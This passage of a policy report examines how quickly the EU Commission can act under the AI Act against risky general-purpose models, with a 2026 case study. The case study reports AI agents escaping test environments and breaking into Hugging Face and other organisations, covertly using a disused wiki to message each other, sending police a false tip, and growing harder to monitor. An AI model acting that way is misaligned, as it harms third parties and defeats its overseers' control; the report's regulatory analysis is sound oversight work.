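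Providers do not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. They must consider it when assessing risks, and it may be a reason to update the Model Report. A near miss can reveal a new ability as clearly as an incident that causes harm, but the office may hear of it much later.

### Qualified alerts and the Scientific Panel

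The Scientific Panel can warn the AI Office without waiting for a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It can therefore warn about a new danger from a model already classified as having systemic risk, or about a capable model that has not been classified.

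An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the Commission's implementing regulation. With 60 members, the panel needs 31 votes to formally warn the office, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The regulation's recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, justify the requirement by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the provider. The requirement protects companies from a warning by a few experts, but it also makes a formal warning harder to issue.

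The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name the provider's point of contact. The panel can add evidence it has gathered. It cannot itself demand documents or test results from a provider, but it can ask the Commission to request information. Early in a capability jump, panel members may therefore have to rely on public tests, published research and what they know from their own work.

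An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Under Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. If the Commission then requests information, evaluates the model or orders measures, the AI Office must inform the Board. Article 90 sets no deadline for any of this. In practice, an alert has force because the Commission would find it hard to ignore a reasoned written warning from most of its own experts.

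#### Who sits on the panel

The Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began two months later. The panel is one of three advisory bodies under the Act, alongside the Board and an Advisory Forum of outside interests (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

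In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) set the number of experts at 60 and required at least four-fifths to come from the EU or certain associated countries. The Commission lists 47 members from EU countries and three from Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. The other ten come from seven countries, including the US, the UK, Canada and China. No country has more than three members. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

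Most of the panel's members work in academia, and the rest work in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Their fields include capability testing, cyber-attacks, providers' security and measuring computation. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. The AI Office could not easily hire so many specialists, and the panel is open to some experts whose nationality would bar them from a post there. But most members have other jobs, so they cannot monitor new models full-time.

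The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by late November 2026. Neither the Commission's page on the panel nor *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the Commission published on 25 November, mentions one. Article 90 does not require the Commission to publish alerts, so the panel may have issued one that was not made public.

The panel has influenced enforcement less formally, by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information about the year's AI agent incidents. When the panel met on 23 November, nearly six months after its appointment, members were still working out the scope of their first projects on evaluation and the main types of risk.

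### Which triggers respond to capability?

Only some of the triggers respond to what a model can do, and providers control most of the information on which they depend.

| Trigger | What it responds to | Who has to notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | Usually training computation | Provider | 2 weeks |
| Designation | Capabilities, tools, size and reach | Commission or panel | None |
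| Lighter evaluation under the Code | Points such as time, computation or new users | Provider | Chosen by provider |
| Model Report update | Changes that undermine the risk assessment | Provider | Before a deliberate change goes on the market, otherwise a "reasonable" time |
| Incident report | Harm | Provider | 2 to 15 days |
| Qualified alert | Suspected systemic risk | 31 panel members | None |

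Outsiders can set off two of the triggers, designation and the qualified alert, but neither has a deadline. The fixed deadlines mostly apply to providers, and most of them start when the provider knows or suspects something. A provider that searches less thoroughly for new abilities will therefore have less to report, although it would break the Code if its evaluations fell short of the state of the art.

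Relying on providers makes sense because they can test a model before anyone else, have full access to it and know how they trained it. If the AI Office had to discover every jump itself, it would need far more specialists and would still start later. The disadvantage is that companies assess the risks of products they want to sell. External evaluators provide a partial check, but before release the provider chooses them and controls their access.

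The Commission has the power to request information and evaluate models to check a provider's account. But officials need a reason to look at a particular model if they are to use these powers well. Published tests, users' experiences and the panel can give them that reason after the model is released.

The office has much less information about a model before its release. A provider may train a model for three months and then use it inside the company for several more. The office may have the notice, the provider's latest forecast and the outline of future models in an earlier Model Report, but the Code does not require the provider to send a report on the new model until that model goes on the market. Unless the office asks sooner or a serious incident occurs, it may know for months that a large model exists without knowing what the model can do.

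## What can the European Commission order, and how long does it take?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make providers of general-purpose AI models hand over documents, open their models to testing, reduce risks and take models off the EU market. It can fine those that refuse. The AI Act sets hardly any time limits for the Commission, so speed depends mainly on how fast officials gather evidence and how long they give the provider to answer. An urgent order could plausibly come two to four weeks after the first warning, although its legal basis is open to challenge. The ordinary procedure would probably take two to six months.

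Under Article 88, as published on ai-act-law.eu, national authorities can only ask the Commission to use these powers. The Commission therefore doesn't have to coordinate 27 countries before it acts, but no national regulator can step in if the AI Office is slow.

| Step | Condition | Whom the Commission must consult first | Provider's main rights | Time limit in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Nobody | None needed, because the talks are informal | None |
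| Information request (Article 91) | The information is necessary to check compliance | Nobody | To know the purpose and legal basis | Commission sets one in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Information is insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | European Artificial Intelligence Board | To know the reasons and to object to an outside expert | Commission sets one for access |
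| Measures (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | Nobody | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is too urgent | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach | Nobody | Preliminary findings, access to the file, at least 21 days to respond, court review | Five years from the breach |

### Dialogue and requests for information

In 2025, a year before it had enforcement powers, the AI Office started technical compliance dialogues, in which it asks providers how they assess and reduce risks and encourages them to improve. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, by the European Commission, describes these talks as a "first tool of choice". The office keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. A cooperative provider could answer an urgent question within a day, but an uncooperative one could use the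 dialogue to gain time. The law doesn't require the office to hold a dialogue before it uses its formal powers.

*Article 91* of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a formal request for information, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The Commission can demand documentation that providers must already keep, and a deadline of a few days seems reasonable for this. It can also request any other information it needs to check compliance, which may take the provider longer to prepare.

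A model provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks a fine the first time, so the Commission doesn't lose weeks repeating the request in a stronger form. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, by contrast, distinguish a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request by decision, which it must answer. The 2026 amendment introduced this distinction in Article 75a, but only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. A company can ignore a simple request about its AI system, but any answer it gives must be correct, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*.

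Before the deadline passes, the provider can ask for more time. The Commission has to consider whether an extension would harm the investigation, so it can refuse one in an emergency.

### Testing the model

Christoph says the powers to request information, evaluate models and order measures are designed to escalate in that order. But according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It has to find its existing information insufficient only if it wants to test whether a provider is complying with the Act. In both cases it must first consult the Board, and the Act doesn't say how long the Board may take.

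*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations and fine proceedings. The Commission can demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights, source code and servers that run the model. It can set a minimum connection speed so that the provider cannot stall the tests with slow responses. It can also order the provider to stop logging the testers' activity, which prevents the provider from learning what the tests contain.

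UK AISI cannot require any of this, but it can begin as soon as a company agrees. The AI Office must first consult the Board and adopt a formal decision specifying the access and the deadline.

The office can bring in outside experts without a long recruitment procedure. The Commission may choose them from a standing list or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must check their independence, including any contract with a provider in the previous 12 months, and how they keep information secure. The independence check may rule out some of the best-qualified people, because specialists often gain experience with the newest models by testing them for the companies. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the rules don't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

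The implementing rules took five months to go from draft to entry into force. The Commission asked for comments on its draft between 12 March and 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, called for "significant improvements". The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

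### Measures and commitments

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to meet the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as those on documentation and copyright policy. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that disregards one.

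The Commission must evaluate a model before ordering its provider to reduce a systemic risk, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article lets the Commission take a model off the market without testing it, but doesn't let it require a better filter on the same evidence. A court might well reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate to their aim. A careful Commission would therefore want strong evidence before ordering a withdrawal.

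Before it orders anything, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This can be faster than an order, because the provider knows its own model and could start work on the first day. But the promises can be too vague to enforce, and Christoph warns that providers would then conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

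The implementing rules let the Commission reopen fine proceedings it has closed if the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly. A later jump in the model's capabilities could meet the second condition.

Providers also have a right to be heard. Article 94 gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before taking a measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

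### Fines

A fine punishes a breach that the provider committed intentionally or negligently. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the breach can be of the provider's duties under the Act, or a failure to supply information, give access to a model or carry out a measure. The maximum is the same in every case:

$$\max(€15 \text{ million},\ 3\% \text{ of worldwide annual turnover})$$

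For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Act's fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover apply to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as harmful manipulation, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains. Press reports often give 7% as the Act's maximum fine, but it does not apply to the duties of model providers. Article 101 also sets no lower maximum for model providers that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

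Fines are too slow to contain a sudden danger. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The provider can also see the Commission's file, partly through outside lawyers and technical experts bound to secrecy, and disputes over confidential documents can add weeks. The law sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

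The Digital Services Act shows how long a fine can take. Its duties began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened cases against X and others within months. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, Christoph writes, but platforms changed their approach once they saw the Commission was using its powers. The possibility of a fine may therefore speed up a response mainly by making providers take the earlier steps seriously.

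The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. If users discover a dangerous ability in one of those models before then, the Commission will find it harder to show that the provider has broken a duty.

### Can the Commission act before it finishes investigating?

Article 5(3) of the AI Act's implementing rules lets the Commission order interim measures, which are temporary orders made before an investigation ends. The Commission can do this before it opens fine proceedings, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Act's own articles on general-purpose models contain no power under that name, and the 2026 amendment didn't add one.

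The Commission can order interim measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This power resembles the one the Commission has over large online platforms under Article 70 of the Digital Services Act, but differs from it in several ways.

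| | Digital Services Act, Article 70 | AI Act implementing rules, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the power | Parliament and Council | Commission |
| When it applies | During proceedings on non-compliance | Before fine proceedings open |
| Danger required | Urgent risk of serious damage to users of the service | Urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests |
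| Evidence required | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
| Duration | Fixed period, renewable | Not specified |
| Fine for ignoring the order | Expressly provided, up to 6% of turnover | Not expressly provided |

The earlier starting point helps in an emergency, since the Commission doesn't have to prepare a formal case first. But the Commission created this power itself, after Parliament and the Council allowed it to lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fine proceedings. A provider could argue in court that a temporary ban on a product is a new power, which only the legislature can create.

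The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the implementing rules only explain how to do so in an emergency. A recital of the rules supports this argument by referring to measures that the Commission requests before it opens proceedings. Neither reading is obviously wrong. Basing an order on both Article 93 and the implementing rules would be legally safer, and would make it clearer that the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring it. A provider that challenged an order in court would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it.

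The need for an infringement matters more in practice, because a jump in capabilities does not in itself breach the Act. Suppose researchers build a tool that lets a released model break into company networks, and the provider had tested the model properly and could not have foreseen this. The provider may have done nothing wrong at that point. If it then failed to reassess the risk or strengthen its safeguards, the Commission could find a breach of Article 55. Before such a breach, the Commission would have to persuade the provider to act or rely on Article 93, which requires no infringement.

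### Acting against the product instead of the model

Many people use a model through an AI system built by the model's developer, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of most such systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The office gained this role on the same day as its powers over models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

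The office's powers over AI systems are in some respects stronger than its powers over models. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The office can also impose penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Article 101 mentions such periodic penalties for model providers, but only in a sentence on how to calculate them, and doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them. A provider that stalls over a model therefore risks a fine much later rather than a penalty for each day of delay.

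Under Article 79, the authority first evaluates whether a risky system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, according to ai-act-law.eu. If the company fails to act in time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 79.5*. These measures come after the evaluation and the deadline for correction, so they can't replace an early interim measure. The AI Office must also notify the national authorities concerned before a restriction, but it needn't wait for their approval.

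The larger problem is that a dangerous system may not break any rule. The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In 2026 the office can enforce mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A chatbot that has become good at hacking may well comply with both if it tells its users that it is an AI.

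Article 82 of the AI Act allows measures against systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. It covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. For a jump in cyber capabilities, it is therefore more useful to act against the underlying model, even though the penalties are weaker.

This part of the Act sets some deadlines for the AI Office, but they are long. If a national authority asks it to investigate a system, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will. That is almost as long as UK AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks. During the negotiations, member states also made opening a case on reasonable suspicion optional rather than mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

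### The fastest lawful path

Suppose the AI Office receives a credible warning that a systemic-risk model can now carry out serious cyber-attacks. The warning might come from the Scientific Panel, a whistleblower or published test results. The table gives plausible durations, in calendar days, for an urgent interim order and for the ordinary route through an evaluation and Article 93.

| Step | Urgent order | Ordinary route | What the law fixes |
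|---|---|---|---|
| Information request and reply | 2–7 | 14–28 | Nothing, the Commission sets the deadline |
| Consulting the Board | – | 7–14 | The duty to consult, but no duration |
| Assembling evidence or evaluating the model | 5–14 | 21–56 | Nothing |
| Structured dialogue | – | 0–28 | Nothing, the dialogue is optional |
| Hearing the provider | After the order | 14 | At least 10 working days, unless too urgent |
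| Preparing and adopting the order | 3–7 | 14–28 | Nothing |
| Carrying out the order | 1–2 | 1–7 | Nothing, the order sets the deadline |
| **Total** | **11–30** | **71–175** | |

Only the hearing has a legal minimum. The other figures are estimates. For the evaluation, the low figure matches the three weeks UK AISI took from its first test of GPT-6.2 Astra to publication. The high figure allows four weeks for external testing, the time the Code of Practice gives as appropriate, and another four to arrange access and experts. The estimates for preparing an order are the least certain because the decision needs legal and political approval within the Commission.

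The urgent column assumes that the office can build its case from existing evidence, such as the provider's own documents and tests by other institutes. If it had to develop a new cyber range, getting a result could take five months. The column also assumes that the case is too urgent for a prior hearing. A hearing would add two weeks, for a total of 25 to 44 days.

The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 less than two weeks after its release, so the lower end of the urgent estimate is credible for a government determined to act. But Commerce did not have to publish a case, whereas the Commission has to identify a likely infringement and be ready to defend its order in court.

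At UK AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of between

$$2^{2.3/4.7} \approx 1.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{5.8/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

over the ordinary route. The model under investigation might not have changed by then, but the provider or its competitors could have released a more capable one. During an urgent procedure of 30 days the growth would be about 16%. Most of the difference comes from steps whose length the Commission largely controls, such as the information deadline, the evaluation and the drafting. It could shorten them by preparing tests, template decisions and contracts with experts in advance.

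### What a market restriction can stop

A model that runs on its provider's servers is the easiest to restrict. The provider can cut off EU customers within hours, and products that other firms have built on the model lose access too. But the Act defines "making available" as supply on the Union market, according to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, so the provider may keep selling the model elsewhere. A criminal outside the EU could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a criminal inside the EU could disguise their location. European security teams would lose a tool that might help them find weaknesses in their own systems. For cyber risks, stronger safeguards for all customers may therefore protect Europeans more than withdrawing the model only from the EU.

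If the provider has published the weights, withdrawal achieves much less. The provider can stop offering the official files, which slows the model's spread, especially among businesses that want to obey the law, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. To prevent those downloads, the Commission would have to issue an order before publication, and the implementing rules allow it to keep a model off the market. But it may not receive the provider's Model Report until the day of release or later, when an order is far less useful.

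The Act has least effect on models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can't restrict the supply of such a model because no customers have it, even if the model is speeding up the company's research or could escape from a test environment. The recital also exempts some other internal uses, but not processes essential to a product that the company sells to others. So a company that uses an unreleased model to help run its public chatbot might still fall under the Act.

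The Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Anthropic at first supplied Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. Before acting against such a model, the Commission would have to show that the Act covered it. Even then, a ban on selling it in Europe would not protect Europeans from any harm its American users caused.

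## How quickly did the EU act on the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

The European Commission sent its first requests for information to AI companies 22 days after its enforcement powers took effect. It probably took 96 days to ask OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. By early December 2026 it had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

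### The break-ins

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents had taken part.

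According to OpenAI's report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model, which did most of the work. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team had noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. OpenAI admitted that such early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

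After the OpenAI case, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* traces this to a configuration error at Irregular, the security company running the tests, which connected the models to the real internet instead of a simulation. UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose before its own incident that month.

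### From the first contact to the December report

On 31 July, Commission officials said that the two companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public and would send more information (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. The Commission could not yet use its new enforcement powers under the AI Act, because they only took effect on 2 August (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

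The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His company represents model providers, so he probably saw the letters or dealt with their recipients. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests on 29 August, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis.

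| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in | Days since the powers began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 7 | – |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | 21 | – |
| 2 August | Commission's enforcement powers begin | 24 | 0 |
| 24 August | First requests for information | 46 | 22 |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the Scientific Panel | 92 | 68 |
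| 6 November | Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (most likely date) | 120 | 96 |
| 23 November | Scientific Panel's second regular meeting | 137 | 113 |
| 24 November | Companies' replies arrive, by one account | 138 | 114 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal proceedings | 148 | 124 |

### When did the specific questions go out?

Press reports give different dates for the EU's questions about the break-ins. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had sent the companies requests about the summer's incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over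 AI Agent Escapes* also dates the Commission's questions to October.

Virkkunen gave a later date, telling journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent "specific questions" to the two companies the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She was in the city for the Web Summit, a technology conference, which puts that Friday at 6 November. She added that the companies had already answered an earlier, general request.

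The October reports may have been about that general request. On the day of the Euronews report, Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days earlier she had told the Scientific Panel about the first round of requests, which went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, beginning with security.

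Other evidence fits 6 November. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which would be one in August and one in November. The European Commission says the Scientific Panel contributed questions after its special meeting on 9 October, so the specific questions cannot have been complete before then. An additional letter in the second half of October is still possible. The wait after the powers began would then have been 75 to 90 days instead of 96, which makes little difference.

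### What the Commission asked

In the first round, the Commission sent questions on safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included Chinese companies. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30, close to the sum of the two groups.

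The safety questions covered the companies' precautions, their use of outside experts to test models and their monitoring of models after release. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so even the general round was relevant to the break-ins. The Commission also sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignores such a request risks a fine.

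A general round of questions lets the AI Office compare companies and may reveal that others have the same weaknesses as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not establish how often models escaped or what they did. In the second round, the Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report every case in which a model had breached containment. It also asked which models were involved, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, safety practices and security as a result.

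The second round included a question about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If developers can no longer follow what their agents are doing, they will notice new abilities and escapes later, and so will the regulators who rely on them.

### Incident reports and news reports

Virkkunen confirmed in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture, because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said other companies, which she did not name, had had incidents.

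In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had found that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission, but the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived.

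OpenAI may not have missed a deadline under the Code of Practice. The deadlines may not have applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face case before the public learned of it, so the wiki case is the clearer example of late detection.

The Scientific Panel had similar concerns. The European Commission convened the special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that speed up the development of their successors. Bot Mutiny reports that the experts warned Virkkunen of inadequate safety practices at leading companies and said many incidents may go unreported. They also said more capable models tend to drift further from the goals their designers set.

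### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exemption. Huxiu argues that these exemptions, combined with the definition of a provider, may leave unreleased models outside the Act's duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

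#### The case against applying the Act

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had entered service because it escaped from a test.

The wording supports him on OpenAI's unreleased model, which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not supplied the model to anyone, and a break-in by the model does not count as supplying it. Constantin (2026) also pointed out in August, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that Europe's rules may not cover this model.

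His argument is weaker for models that were already on the EU market when the incidents occurred. The exemption covers only work before release, so a company testing a released model cannot rely on it in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. For each model, the Commission would have to establish whether the company had first supplied it in the EU before the incident.

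#### The case for applying it

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The Act's provisions on scope do not list harm in the EU as a reason to cover an unreleased model. The official's phrase resembles the definition of systemic risk, which includes a significant impact on the Union market. But that definition describes the risks a provider must manage and does not extend the Act to more models.

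The exception for testing in real-world conditions looks more promising because the agents acted on real systems, but an accidental break-in fits the Act's definition of such testing poorly. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data on whether the system complies with the rules. OpenAI was not trying to find out how its models performed on Hugging Face's servers.

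The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the wording. A law against large-scale harm from the most capable models would have a serious gap if it did not cover them until release, and EU courts consider a law's purpose when they interpret it. Even on this reading, the Commission would have to show an effect on the EU. Euronews reported that the attack affected customers there, but Hardwareluxx reported that it left other customers' models and datasets on Hugging Face untouched.

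#### A failure to assess the risk

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI's admission about the signals in May could serve as evidence of such a failure.

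A company could also reasonably argue that Article 55 applies only to models already on the market, and that "development" means further work on those models or risks that arise in training and appear later. But that reading would let it run its most dangerous tests on an unreleased model with no duty under Article 55 to assess the danger to outsiders.

The duties for model providers started to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the July break-ins. A company could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended before that date. Failures that continued after it, such as inadequate containment, would be easier to punish.

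The dispute also affects incident reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but may not require companies to report future incidents. If companies can legally leave some escapes unreported, the AI Office will depend even more on the press and outside researchers.

### Was the response too slow?

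Virkkunen presents the requests as evidence that the EU is enforcing its rules. In Dublin she said the Commission was ready to "take all necessary steps" to make companies comply. In Lisbon she said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow. She has also said that evaluating today's models takes a high level of expertise and enough time.

Critics wanted the EU to do more, and sooner. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, calling Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". The Alliance made this criticism on 30 July, before the new powers took effect, and Commission officials said the next day that they were in contact with both companies. It is therefore fairer to criticize the EU for not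 responding publicly than for not acting.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The specific questions came just after the first three months, and formal proceedings in December or January would still fall within the first six. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have also urged EU leaders to follow the requests with stronger measures, up to fines and the removal of models from the market. Uuk reports that these organisations want the EU to check what providers claim about themselves.

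The longest delay was the 74 days between the first, general round of questions and the second, more specific round on 6 November. The Commission took about three weeks to send the general questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic took 18 days to answer the specific ones, if KultureGeek's date for the replies is right. During the 74 days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At UK AISI's estimated rate of progress, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown by about 43% over the same period.

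The Commission has not explained the delay. The AI Office's small safety unit had to analyse replies from about 10 companies. OpenAI published its full account of the attack only on 26 August, two days after the first requests went out. The legal uncertainty may have required careful drafting. The Scientific Panel did not hold its special meeting until October.

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was somewhat faster. It had subpoenaed both companies for documents about safety incidents by mid-October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That was about three weeks before the most likely date of the European Commission's specific questions. But the FTC was using long-established powers to look for breaches of consumer law, so it did not first have to decide whether a new AI law covered tests.

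The episode is weak evidence of how quickly the Commission could act in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face was over before the powers took effect, and the companies had already disclosed their incidents, so a Commission order could not have stopped the incidents. If an attack had still been in progress, the Commission might have used its urgent powers instead of writing letters. The 96 days are better evidence of how quickly a new authority handles an ordinary investigation, and an office with experienced staff and questions prepared in advance would probably need less time.

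The Commission still had reason to hurry, because agents kept causing trouble while it gathered information. In October Anthropic's models tried to access government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, Engadget reports. Asking the companies specific questions in September might not have prevented this, but it would have given the AI Office earlier evidence on whether their new precautions were working.

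### Possible formal proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, but that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings in either month would come roughly five to seven months after the attack on Hugging Face.

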